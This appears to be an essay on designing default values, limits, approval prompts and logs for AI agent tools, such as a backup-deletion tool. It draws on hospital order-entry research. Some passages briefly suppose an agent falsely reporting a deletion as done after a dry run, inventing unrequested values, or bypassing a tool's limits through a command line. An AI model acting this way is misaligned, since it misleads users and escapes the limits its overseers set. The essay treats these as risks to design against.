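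The dry-run setting has a risky default of its own. According to the documentation, a request with `?dryRun` and no value allows side effects, so a developer who forgets to add `=All` makes the change for real. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, describes a milder problem in the command-line tool, where a bare `--dry-run` ran the weaker check on the user's computer. Kubernetes' developers planned to make users state which kind they wanted.

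Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up cloud infrastructure, comes closer to the full five steps. *terraform plan command* explains that a user can save a plan to a file that contains every value and option. The user reviews the file and passes it to a second command, `apply`, which makes only the changes in the plan. Nobody can add options at that point because, according to *terraform apply command*, the file already contains the final decisions.

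Terraform also refuses to apply a saved plan that is out of date. It keeps its own record of the infrastructure and gives each new version a higher serial number. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the plan file includes the serial number from when the plan was created, and `apply` compares it with the latest one. But a change that someone makes directly in the cloud account doesn't create a new version of Terraform's record, so this check probably misses it.

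The larger risk for agents is that Terraform treats passing the plan file as approval and runs the plan without a further prompt, even if the plan deletes things. That suits a team whose members review the file first. But an agent that can both create and apply a plan can approve its own deletions, so someone has to make sure that only a reviewed file is applied.

Some web services accept requests marked "validate only", which check a command without carrying it out. These checks can be much less informative than a dry run. Google's Ads API returns only errors for such requests, so a valid request with an unwanted default produces an empty reply, from which the user can tell that the command will work but not what it will do.

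A validation request can cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. *Validating a Resource*, from the business software maker Oro, explains that Oro's service processes the request and then undoes the changes to the database. The service can't undo changes made elsewhere, and the documentation gives the example of a deleted file. A backup tool built this way could delete the backups during the preview.

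### Labeling where each value came from

Users can't tell from a complete list of values which ones to question. When the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority published its 324 incidents, Erin Sparnon advised hospitals to consider whether their software lets users easily tell user-entered data from system-entered data. The prompt for an agent's command needs more than these two categories, because the agent can also choose values. In the backup example, four labels are enough: user, agent, tool default and environment. The environment label covers the computer's settings and anything the application adds.

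Labeling the values correctly takes information from both the server and the client. The server can distinguish the values that arrived in the call from those it added, so it can label the defaults and the settings it read. It can't determine whether the agent took 365 from the user's message or made it up, but the client has the message and can check. A cautious design would have the client apply the "user" label only to values that appear in the user's own words or that the user typed into a form, and label every other value in the call "agent". If the user wrote "older than a year", the prompt could show 365 as the agent's value with the phrase beside it. The model shouldn't assign these labels, since a model that invents a value may also attribute it to the user.

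Before submitting a form, a client that fills blank fields with defaults, as MCP's TypeScript SDK can do, has to record which fields it filled. Otherwise, that information is easily lost. Some values must be hidden but still need a label showing their source. A Terraform plan file contains passwords and other secrets as plain text, and a resolved command could expose an access key in the same way. The approval prompt can show that the key comes from the application's settings without displaying the key.

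Google's *What is Server-side Apply?* (2021) describes a Kubernetes feature that records which person or program manages each field of an object and reports a conflict when someone else tries to change that field. An approval prompt could use a similar record to show where each value in a command came from.

Labels could plausibly catch some errors. In the phenytoin case, the words "system default" next to the frequency might have prompted the community pharmacist to call the hospital. But Sparnon's advice came from incident reports, not from tests of labeled screens, and labels could backfire. Several surgeons in the tonsillectomy study took the default as expert advice, and a user who thinks the same way may be reassured by "tool default". The label "Nobody chose this value for your request" would be clumsier but harder to mistake for a recommendation.

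### Two prompts for the same deletion

The first prompt below shows the passed arguments. It assumes that the user made the request on December 5, 2026.

```
The agent wants to run delete_backups

  database: "billing"

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

The second shows the resolved command for the same 400 nightly backups and their snapshots.

```
Permanently delete 370 backups of "billing" and their 370 snapshots?

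Deletes:  October 31, 2025 to November 4, 2026
Keeps:    the 30 most recent backups

  Minimum age         30 days    tool default
  Include snapshots   yes        tool default
  System              live       environment (this computer's settings)
  Database            billing    user ("the billing database")
  Dry run             no         tool default

Command 7C1E-40B2. This approval expires in 10 minutes.

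[Delete 740 files]   [Change a value]   [Cancel]
```

The first prompt is accurate, but the user can't tell from it that the command will delete last year's year-end backup. The second prompt gives the user several chances to notice the problem. The count is more than ten times the 35 backups the user meant to delete, the dates include December 31, and a label shows that the 30-day limit didn't come from the request. The dates also replace the moving limit of "30 days" with a fixed range. The code identifies the version of the command that the server will run, and the user doesn't need to read it.

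The second prompt takes longer to read, and the server needs access to the file list to prepare it. If a tool sends an email or starts a payment at another company, the server may not be able to predict the effects. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* describes an example in Knative, an add-on for Kubernetes. Knative's dry run fills in defaults but doesn't contact outside systems, so it can't look up which version of a program a label such as "latest" refers to. An accurate prompt would mark that value as unresolved.

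### Does visibility make pre-filled values safe?

The Model Context Protocol's developers considered the safety of pre-filled values when they extended elicitation. At first, a server could set defaults only for yes-or-no fields. Proposal SEP-1034, which the project has since adopted, also allowed defaults for text, numbers and lists of choices.

The defaults were meant to save users from typing obvious information by hand. In the proposal's example, a tool for replying to email could open a form with the recipient and subject already filled in. Supporting this took about ten lines of code in one client, and older clients could ignore the new feature. The proposal's "Security Implications" section lists "no new security concerns" and gives as one reason that users can see and change the default values before submitting the form.

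This is mostly right about attackers. The server that sends the form also receives the answer, so a malicious server can ignore the answer and use any value. It doesn't need a default to do harm. A default also doesn't make users reveal a secret. At most, it gives a malicious server a record suggesting that the user agreed to a value the server chose.

The claim is much weaker if it means that people will catch wrong values. Most of the Pennsylvania reports that gave a source for the error involved a default that someone had failed to change. The resident in the phenytoin case could have edited the frequency, and the surgeons interviewed about the tonsillectomy default had not noticed it. In each case, the software probably met the proposal's conditions, because the value was on the screen and the clinician could change it.

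Showing defaults sometimes helps. Prescribers in the Bronx trial often overrode the default they saw, which they couldn't have done if it had been hidden. The hospital evidence therefore supports showing defaults, but not treating a submitted form as proof that the user considered every value.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Elicitation*, recommends that clients pre-fill form fields with default values and requires them to let users review and edit their answers. It defines the response "accept" as explicit approval, such as a click on "Submit" or "OK". A user who clicks "Submit" without reading the form sends the same response as one who checked every field. A client could reduce this ambiguity by recording which fields the user edited, but an unedited field could still mean that the user read the default and agreed with it.

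Pre-filling the fields is also only a "should" in the specification, and SEP-1034 let clients ignore defaults altogether. The proposal's argument based on visibility doesn't apply when the user sees an empty box and the software uses a default anyway.

How much a wrong value matters depends on the field. A wrong subject line in an email is slightly embarrassing, but a wrong age limit in a deletion form can erase a company's records. Not having to type "365" is a small convenience compared with that risk.

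### Which values to show first

Showing every value can make the important one hard to find. For the 20-parameter web service that Li and colleagues tested, a full prompt could have 17 lines of settings the user had never thought about. Kubernetes users had the same problem with its dry run, where the server returned the finished object and changes were hard to find in a large one. The developers added `kubectl diff`, which shows only the differences between the current object and the one the request would produce.

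A deletion needs a different summary, because a list of 370 removed files is no easier to read than the full list of 400. AWS advises developers to highlight the key decision factors and store the full context where the reviewer can open it. The most useful fact about the backup command is its effect, so the sample prompt opens with the number of files and the word "permanently". The settings that determine the effect come next, starting with those the user didn't supply. The database name comes lower because the user already knows it, but it would belong at the top if the agent had guessed it.

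If a prompt is long, developers could put the remaining values behind a "show all" link, but that would hide them again from anyone who didn't open it. That is acceptable for a setting such as a search timeout, where a wrong value does little harm, but developers can't always tell which settings are harmless. The pre-checked box in the desmopressin case must have looked like an administrative detail. `include_snapshots` could look just as minor to a developer who has never had to restore a database.

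Describing the effects provides some protection against such misjudgments. Even if the developer had put the snapshot setting behind the link, the first line of the sample prompt would still show that the command deletes 370 snapshots. But many users don't know how many backups they have, so numbers alone are a weak check. With a limit of 90 days, the prompt would show 310 deletions, and these users might find that as reasonable as 370 or 35. The line about what the command keeps is easier to judge, because someone who needs last year's records can see that the 30 most recent backups won't include them.

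## Choosing, limiting and maintaining default values

An approval prompt helps only if someone reads it carefully, so developers should also try to keep bad values from reaching it. For each parameter, a developer can keep the default, choose a less harmful one, limit the allowed range, require an explicit value, or remove the parameter from the model's control and set it in code. Each option prevents one kind of error but makes another possible. The table applies these options to the age limit in `delete_backups`, which defaults to 30 days although the user meant 365.

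| Option | In the backup tool | Error it prevents | Error it can create |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the default | The tool uses 30 days | The model makes up an age | The tool deletes backups the user wanted |
| Choose a less harmful default | The tool uses 3,650 days, or does a dry run | A large accidental deletion | The tool deletes too little, and the user thinks the job is done |
| Limit the range | The tool accepts 90 to 3,650 days | An extreme value, such as 0 days | The tool blocks a legitimate request |
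| Require a value | Every call must contain an age | The tool silently uses 30 days | The model makes up an age |
| Remove it from the model's control | The server reads the age from the company's retention policy | The model makes up an age | The approver never sees an outdated policy value |

### Less harmful defaults

A safer default may fit fewer requests than the old one, but it does less damage when it doesn't fit. If `delete_backups` had defaulted to 3,650 days, the billing request would have deleted nothing, because the oldest backup was 400 days old. The user would probably have noticed that the storage was still full and asked again.

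The safer direction is clear in this case because a user can delete a leftover file later but may never recover a deleted one. In medicine it is often unclear, since too much phenytoin can poison a patient and too little may lead to more seizures. In software, too, a higher default limit on search results shows an agent more records, but Pan points out that a very high one can make a large request time out.

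Making a dry run the default goes further than changing the 30-day limit. If the agent leaves out `dry_run`, the tool reports that it would delete 370 backups, and someone has to make a second call to delete them. The 30-day limit still applies, but its effect is visible before any backups are lost. The agent might report the job as finished after the dry run, so the tool's reply should begin with "Nothing deleted yet".

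This protection works only if the model omits the parameter. A model that has learned that deletions take two calls may set `dry_run: false` on the first call. Pan therefore argues that a parameter that determines whether an action is reversible shouldn't be in the model's schema. The developer could instead offer two tools, one that previews a deletion and one that carries it out after a person has approved the preview.

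### Clinical evidence on dose limits

Hospital software uses soft limits, which trigger a warning that the user can override, and hard limits, which block the order. *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (Balasuriya, Vyles and colleagues, 2017) compared how prescribers in two pediatric intensive care units responded before and after the hospital introduced a new set of limits. The old system had only soft limits, and prescribers submitted 27 of 30 flagged orders unchanged.

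| Response after the change | Soft limit | Hard limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted unchanged | 65.7% | 7.4% |
| Dose reduced | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| Order canceled | 9.5% | 64% |

These figures count responses, not errors. Some of the orders that prescribers submitted unchanged were probably right for the patient, and they may have re-entered some canceled orders in another form. Hospitals also usually set hard limits at more extreme doses, where more orders are wrong, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

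Infusion pumps show a similar split between soft and hard limits. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal unit from 2014 to 2016. Staff overrode 8,075 of 10,168 warnings about a soft maximum (79%). The hard maximum stopped all 160 attempts to exceed it, about one attempt per 2,300 infusions. Some of these attempts were for many times the permitted dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of the 160 and judged that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, staff may only have been trying to fill the tubing quickly.

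A hard limit would also block an unusually high dose for the rare patient who needs one, so a neonatal unit in Helsinki kept only soft limits. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* explains that the unit's researchers set each preliminary limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves room for rounding.

Whether dose limits reduce the number of errors is less certain. *The impact of paediatric dose range checking software* (Neame, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports overdosing errors in 12 of 847 prescriptions (1.4%) before a children's hospital introduced range checks and in 9 of 684 (1.3%) afterwards. With only 21 errors in total, the study could easily have missed a halving of the rate. Among 60 reported overdosing incidents, the harm was less severe after the change. The software may have caught the most extreme doses and missed moderate ones, but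 the study wasn't designed to establish the reason.

### Restricted choices and calculated doses

Hospitals have improved more by removing a calculation or a free choice than by checking its result. *The Impact of Technology on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Intensive Care* (Howlett, Butler and colleagues, 2020) examines an Irish unit where prescribers used to calculate each infusion's drug mixture from the child's weight. The hospital replaced this with standard concentrations for four weight bands, usually with one normal and one high-strength option.

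The share of infusion orders with errors fell from 29.0% (40 of 138) to 14.6% (36 of 246) while prescribers still wrote on paper, so electronic ordering can't explain the drop. A year after the unit introduced electronic orders, the rate was 8.4%, although the further fall was not statistically significant. The error rate for all orders hardly changed (10.2% before and 9.8% after), and duplicate orders became more common. The study followed one unit over time with no control group.

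Letting software calculate the dose also seems to help. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 55% of hand-calculated pediatric infusion orders contained an error, compared with 6% of those from an online calculator, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* reports a randomized trial of a pediatric dosing app in simulated resuscitations. Staff using the app gave a dose more than 10% wrong in 41 of 265 cases (15.5%), compared with 94 of 260 (36.2%) with conventional methods. Many of the remaining errors may have come from preparing the drug, which staff using the app still got wrong in about a fifth of cases.

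The evidence for restricting the menu of routes is weaker because hospitals tend to introduce the restriction alongside many other changes. *Prescribing errors in children* reports that potentially harmful errors fell from 18.4 to 10.5 per 100 prescriptions when a Zurich children's hospital adopted order entry with restricted routes. Dosing errors were the most common kind after the change, which is consistent with a restriction that didn't address doses.

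Restrictions also caused errors in the Irish unit. A limit on decimal places prevented a prescriber from ordering the correct dose of diazoxide, 7.75 milligrams. Another prescriber picked a vasopressin infusion with 50 units from the list instead of the one with 5 units. Nine of the 31 errors that Howlett and colleagues attributed to the technology in the last study period came from altering a standard order, for example when instructions for an injection stayed on an order for an oral drug.

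Prescribers could also type a free-form order, which had no limits. In the last study period, 21.9% of free-form orders contained an error, compared with 9.2% of other orders. Unusual orders are harder to write, so the missing limits may not account for the whole difference. An agent with access to a general command line has a similar way around a tool's limits. If `delete_backups` rejects an age of 30 days, the agent may still be able to delete the files directly, so the storage system has to enforce the limit too.

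### Wrong values within the range

A range check tests whether a value would be acceptable for some group of cases, not whether it matches what this user meant or what this patient needs. If `delete_backups` accepts anything from 7 to 3,650 days, 30 and 365 both pass. Raising the minimum to 90 would reject 30, but a call with 90 would still delete 310 backups instead of the 35 that a call with 365 would delete.

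One error in Howlett and colleagues' study shows the same limitation. A prescriber chose the standard heparin order for treating a blood clot when the patient needed the dose for preventing one. Both are normal doses, so a range wide enough for all patients has to accept both. A hard limit can, however, stop an error like the 65,610-milligram aspirin order.

A check that uses more context can allow a narrower range of values. Two of the Irish errors involved newborns whose morphine orders had a dose range meant for older children, and the hospital responded by creating separate orders for the two groups. The backup tool could require at least 365 days for the live system and only 7 for the test system. That check would depend on the server correctly identifying the system it is connected to, just as the morphine check depends on someone choosing the right age group.

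A limit on the effect can catch an error that a limit on the parameter misses. Suppose the server blocks any call that would delete more than 20% of a database's backups. It would prevent deleting 370 of 400 (92.5%) and allow deleting the intended 35 (8.75%). But this is still a range check, so it would also allow a call that deleted the wrong 35.

### Limits in a tool schema

A revised schema for the backup tool might look like this.

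```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "database": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["billing", "orders", "payroll"]
    },
    "older_than_days": {
      "type": ["integer", "null"],
      "minimum": 90,
      "maximum": 3650,
      "description": "Minimum age in days. Use null if the user gave no age."
    },
    "dry_run": { "type": "boolean", "default": true }
  },
  "required": ["database", "older_than_days"],
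  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` keyword lists the allowed databases, and `minimum` and `maximum` limit the age. The model has to fill in the age, but it may write null. The last line bans undeclared parameters, so a server that enforces the schema will reject a misnamed `older_than` instead of ignoring it. The developer left out `include_snapshots`, and the server always keeps the snapshots. Since the `default` keyword only describes a value, the tool's code must also treat a missing `dry_run` as true.

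The numerical limits may never reach the model. Several AI services can force a model's output to fit a schema, but they support only some of JSON Schema's keywords. AWS lists `minimum` and `maximum` as unsupported in its Bedrock service, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical constraints as unsupported too. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most helpers in its software kits remove such limits before sending the schema. The model could therefore write an age of 5 without breaking any rule it was given, so the server has to check the number.

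Developers can work around this by listing the permitted numbers. Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, for example, lists the integers from 1 to 10 as the permitted numbers of passengers in a flight search. The backup tool could likewise offer 90, 180, 365 and 730 days. A short list is also easier for a person to check, but a user who wants 400 days would have to choose another value.

### Required fields and strict function calling

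Requiring the age prevents the tool from silently using 30 days. Pan recommends requiring any consequential parameter that the model needs to set, because its value then appears in the call instead of staying hidden. But a model can't make a valid call without a required value, so it may invent one, as some models did in Tzanis and Klontzas's tests.

The revised schema allows null, so the model can report that the user gave no age. This works only if the server responds to null by asking the user or refusing to continue. If the server replaces null with 30, it restores the hidden default. The model may still not use null, so the developer needs to test the tool with incomplete requests.

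Strict function calling makes a tool call fit its schema. Anthropic does this by restricting the text the model can produce at each step to text that keeps the call valid. If the schema has an age field that accepts an integer or null, the value will always be one of those, but the model can still write an integer that the user never mentioned.

Providers treat optional parameters differently in strict mode. OpenAI's *Function calling* requires developers to mark every parameter as required and to ban undeclared ones, so a parameter can be optional only by allowing null. The revised schema would therefore also need to list `dry_run` as required, and the model would have to write true, false or (if the developer allows it) null. The tool's default for a missing `dry_run` would never apply. Anthropic lets the model omit optional parameters in strict tools. In its flight example, the passenger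 count is optional and the user's request for flights to Tokyo doesn't mention it, so the search tool may still have to fill in a number.

OpenAI's rule can cause trouble for a tool designed for missing values. If the backup tool kept an explicit null, as the PHP library described earlier does, and its code treated null as "no minimum age", the call would delete all 400 backups.

This can happen even if the developer hasn't chosen strict mode. OpenAI's Responses API, the only API through which GPT-6 Astra can call tools, tries to convert a schema to strict form unless the developer turns this off. If the conversion fails, the API allows calls that may not match the schema. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API is not strict by default.

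OpenAI's example of an optional parameter lets a temperature unit be text or null, but the list of allowed values contains only Celsius and Fahrenheit. Under the ordinary rules of JSON Schema, that list would rule out null. A developer who wants a "not specified" option should add null or a named value such as "not_specified" to the list, then test whether the model can use it.

### Values that only the server can supply

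If the application already has a value, the model doesn't need to supply it. In OpenAI's example, a customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the developer can offer a `submit_refund` tool with no parameters and have the code add the order number. Pan recommends the same approach for user identities and permissions.

The Python kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does this with resolvers, the feature behind the bookshop's stock lookup. A resolver is a function the developer attaches to a parameter. The server runs it before the tool and passes the result to the tool as an argument, so the model can't see or set the value.

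In the backup tool, a resolver could read the minimum age from the company's retention policy, so the model could neither omit the age nor make one up. But an approval prompt that lists only the passed arguments would show just the word "billing", and if the age in the policy file were still 30 days, the user would lose the same backups as before. The problem is worse in the refund tool, because its call contains no arguments. Resolvers prevent the model from inventing values but can create a hidden default, so a tool that uses them for consequential values also needs an approval prompt that shows the effective arguments.

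Resolvers are only as reliable as the data they read. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns against taking a user's identity from the headers of a web request, because the client can set them to anything.

A resolver can also ask the user only when the answer matters. In the bookshop example, an order for a book in stock goes through without a question. If the book is out of stock, the resolver asks whether the customer wants to wait two to three weeks, and the order fails if the customer declines to answer. The backup tool could ask only when a deletion would exceed 20% of the backups.

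Developers have to include resolved values in the question, because any resolver may run again when the call resumes after the user's answer. The retention period, for example, might have changed from 365 to 30 days by then. The kit matches each answer to the exact question, so if the question contains the number of days, the change produces a new question and the user has to answer again. If the question is only "Delete old backups?", the earlier "yes" still counts, and the tool runs with a number the user never approved.

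### A rule for keeping a default

Whether to keep a default or ask for a value depends on how often the default fits and how much harm it does when it doesn't. If the default fits with probability *p* and a reviewer catches a misfit with probability *d*, the default causes an uncaught error with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If each uncaught error does harm *H*, the expected harm of keeping the default is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H*.

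Asking costs *c* each time for the interruption. People also make mistakes when they answer, so an error remains with probability *e*, and the expected cost of asking is *c* + *eH*. The developer should keep the default when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H* < *c* + *eH*.

*c* and *H* have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. The following figures are made up for illustration. The default fits 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), reviewers catch 60% of misfits (*d* = 0.6), a question costs 2, and 0.5% of answers are wrong (*e* = 0.005). An uncaught error then occurs in 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of calls that use the default.

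| Harm from an error | Expected cost of keeping the default | Expected cost of asking | Cheaper option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.25 | Keep the default |
| About 133 | 2.67 | 2.67 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 200 | 52 | Ask |

Setting the two costs equal gives the threshold, *H* = 2 / (0.02 − 0.005), or about 133. A wrong limit on a routine search is probably below it, while the loss of a company's year-end backups is far above it.

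The threshold depends heavily on what share of misfits reviewers catch. When the default is hidden, they can catch almost none, so *d* is close to 0 and the threshold falls to about 44. Hospital staff in the Sydney audit caught 13% of system-related errors, and a *d* of 0.13 would put the threshold at about 52. If reviewers caught 90% of misfits, the default would cause no more errors than asking, and asking would never be worth the interruption.

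Asking can reduce harm only if *e* is lower than the error rate with the default, here 2%. This matters for required fields because an agent may fill in the field itself without consulting the user. If it gets the field wrong in 3% of calls, it does worse than the default at every level of harm.

Because *H* is an average over all uncaught misfits, rare disasters can account for most of it. If one misfit in 50 does 10,000 units of harm and the rest do 10 each, the average is about 210, and the developer should ask even though most misfits are trivial. The rule also assumes that people answer each question with the same care, although frequent questions may make them less careful.

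Developers can use the left side of the formula to compare two defaults. Suppose a dry run is wrong for 90% of calls, because users usually want the deletion, and each unnecessary dry run counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.90 per call. Deleting immediately matches what users want far more often, but its expected loss in the last row of the table is 200.

### Outdated defaults

A suitable default can become outdated. Nine of the 324 reports in the Pennsylvania study indicated that a hospital needed to update a default to match current clinical practice. That is a small share, but staff would report an outdated value only if they knew that practice had changed.

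Howlett and colleagues describe a hospital where, according to a 2009 study by Kadmon and colleagues, an order-entry system cut medication errors from 8.2% to 1.4%. Error rates later rose, so the hospital reviewed the system. In a study eight years after the first, Kadmon's team found that errors fell again once the hospital had added weight-based dose limits and default doses. The hospital had to maintain the system to keep its benefit, and here that included adding new defaults.

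Hospitals rely mainly on the people who use the software to find such problems. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 staff members at three Sydney hospitals. The staff said that clinicians found most system-related errors, but that nurses often had difficulty finding them because they had to work out what the prescriber had intended. Support teams also ran reports from the record system, such as a monthly list of pharmacists' interventions, to see whether an error was recurring.

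One of the hospitals' fixes was a warning about the default start time that had delayed antibiotics. If the first dose is more than an hour away, the software now asks the doctor whether this is intentional. Staff believed such changes helped, but the study didn't measure their effect. Some staff also warned that redesigning the software had introduced new kinds of error.

An agent's tool is less likely to get such feedback, because users can't report a default as outdated if they never saw it. Each consequential default therefore needs a named owner and a review date. Pan suggests writing one sentence about what the default does in ordinary use and asking whether someone would defend that sentence in a design review. For the backup tool, the record might look like this.

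| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Default | `older_than_days` = 365, version 4 |
| Effect | If the user gives no age, the tool deletes backups more than a year old |
| Reason | The finance team needs one full year of backups |
| Owner | Head of database operations |
| Next review | June 1, 2027, or earlier if the retention policy changes |

### Changing a default

When a developer changes a default, every call that omits the parameter does something different, and the schema may not show the change if the value is only in the tool's code. Developers should treat this as a breaking change by giving the tool a new version number and telling the people who run agents with it. A client's stored permission to run the tool without asking again should expire when the version changes.

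The team can test a new default on past requests before releasing it. For the backup tool, the developer could dry-run each of last month's calls with the old and new values. If the default changed from 30 days to 7, the comparison would list the 23 additional billing backups that the tool would delete. The test can't determine which result the users wanted, but it shows which calls the owner should examine.

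### Logging effective arguments

Many agent logs contain only the call the model wrote. Pan recommends recording the effective arguments in a separate field, so that someone investigating an error can see which defaults applied. A useful log also records the source of each value and the version of the tool. If the 30-day default is wrong, the company can then find every deletion that used it and restore the files while the snapshots still exist. The log should mask passwords and access keys.

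The tool itself has to record the effective arguments, because other software may change a call before it reaches the tool. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) presents a program that rewrites tool calls to protect the user's privacy. If an agent sends a weather service the full address of a cancer hospital, the program replaces it with "New York, NY". It also deletes optional fields that contain private information, and the tool may then fill them with its defaults. The agent's log would show values that the tool never received.

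### Warning signs

Once the log shows where values came from, the owner of a default can track how often people change it. With the illustrative figures above, reviewers edit the value in 3% of calls and miss an error in 2%. If the default becomes outdated and fits only 80% of calls, edits rise to 12% and missed errors to 8%. The owner sees only the edits, but a fourfold increase in them is good reason to suspect that missed errors have risen too.

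A low rate of edits is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the default fits or that nobody notices it, as with the surgeons who were unaware of the new tonsillectomy default. Reversals provide a second sign, since people may restore a deleted file or cancel an order after discovering a mistake they missed at approval. Overrides can also reveal a bad limit. Balasuriya and colleagues concluded that the old dose alerts, which prescribers nearly always overrode, were often clinically irrelevant.

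Both signs depend on someone noticing the error. To find errors that no one notices, the owner can compare the user's request with the effective arguments in a random sample of calls each month, much as the Sydney pharmacists reviewed patients' records.

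## When confirmation catches errors and when it fails

A range check that accepts both 30 and 365 days doesn't show which one the user of the backup tool meant, so the last safeguard is often a person's confirmation. This can take three forms. A plain confirmation needs only a click on "yes" or "OK". With re-entry, the person must type the critical value, such as the minimum age of the backups. With outside clearance, the tool blocks the action until someone else, such as a database administrator, releases it. Hospitals have tested all three in randomized trials, but none of the trials concerned default values.

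### How often prescribers override drug alerts

Drug alerts, which appear while a prescriber is writing an order, are probably the confirmation requests that prescribers see most. Prescribers override an alert when they go ahead with the order anyway. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), and individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. A meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported 90% (85 to 95).

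An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prescriber may have information the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians checked the patients' records to see whether the override was justified. Depending on the study, 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% of interaction alert overrides.

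Dose alerts matter most here because an unsuitable default often produces an unusual dose. Prescribers overrode 82% to 97% of these alerts, and between 11% and 56% of those overrides were inappropriate. The resident who overrode the phenytoin alert therefore did what most prescribers do with a dose alert, and usually it would have been fine.

Many alerts are irrelevant, which gives prescribers little reason to read the next one. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* classified only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) as clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across all drugs is probably higher. But for those 20 drugs, a physician who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 93% of the time.

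An alert can also reach the wrong person. Baysari reports, from watching and interviewing prescribers at work, that the physician who received an alert was often not the one who had decided on the drug, and that the alerts didn't lead the two to discuss it. A company could make the same mistake by sending the backup prompt to an engineer who doesn't know how long the finance team needs its records.

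Requiring a response to an alert doesn't necessarily solve this. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, randomized 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about combining warfarin with an NSAID, which raises the risk of bleeding. One was a commercial alert that needed no response, and the other required one. Clinicians dropped the drug that triggered the alert after 28% of the passive alerts (154 of 560) and 25% of the alerts that required a response (114 of 464). The confidence interval for the odds of an inappropriate order runs from 31% lower to 116% higher with the required response, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

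### One click versus typing the patient's identity

A more encouraging trial dealt with orders placed in the wrong patient's chart. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first built a search called retract-and-reorder to count such orders without relying on people to report them. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, it finds orders that a provider places for one patient, withdraws within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

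To check the measure, researchers telephoned providers soon after such events. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were real wrong-patient orders. Researchers then applied the measure to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders, or 58 per 100,000 orders. About one in six providers had placed at least one. Voluntary reports had previously suggested nine a year at an average hospital.

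The researchers randomly assigned 4,028 providers to three groups. The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 901,776 ordering sessions.

| Group | What the provider had to do | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Nothing extra | 1 (reference) |
| One click | Confirm the displayed name, gender and age with a single click | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Re-entry | Type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

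These events are rare, so the odds ratios amount to about 16% fewer events with one click and 40% fewer with re-entry. At the 2009 rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, one click would prevent about 9 and re-entry about 23, which leaves about 35 even with re-entry.

Re-entry probably works better than one-click confirmation because the software, rather than the provider, compares the intended patient with the open chart. With one click, the provider has to notice that the name on the screen is the wrong one. If a distracted physician has the wrong chart open and types the intended patient's initials, the software will stop the order even if the physician never read the name on the screen.

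Adelman and colleagues tested patient identity, not default values. A physician nearly always knows which patient an order is for. Users of a backup tool may know how old a backup must be before they can do without it, but few could say from memory whether the tool should delete snapshots. Asking users to re-enter a value they don't have in mind gives the software nothing to compare.

The measure also misses some errors. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, point out that it finds only errors that providers caught themselves, and that it can't currently detect a wrong drug or dose. A provider who doesn't notice a mistake won't withdraw the order. The trial therefore shows that re-entry reduces the errors people would have noticed within minutes, and any claim about its effect on other errors is an extrapolation.

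The same review describes other searches that cover more kinds of error. One looks for drug orders that a prescriber stops soon after placing them. In the study that introduced this search, 66% of orders stopped within 45 minutes had been inappropriate. An agent's developer could look for a similar pattern, such as a user cancelling a command and soon afterwards approving it with one value changed. This would detect wrong defaults as well as wrong targets, but only for actions that the user can undo.

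### Copied answers, forced delays and clearer names

An emergency department in the Bronx later tried a similar re-entry check that asked for the patient's initials and year of birth. Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, report that retract-and-reorder events fell 35%, from 6.1 a week to 4.0. This is close to Adelman and colleagues' result, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison with only about 32 events in the eight weeks after the change, so chance could account for some of the drop.

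The Bronx team also identified a way the check could fail. The box covered about three quarters of the screen, but the header with the patient's details was still readable behind it. A clinician could copy the initials and birth year from the header and pass the check even with the wrong patient's chart open. An approval prompt that displays "Minimum age: 30 days" above a box asking for the minimum age has the same flaw. The prompt has to hide the tool's value until the user has entered one.

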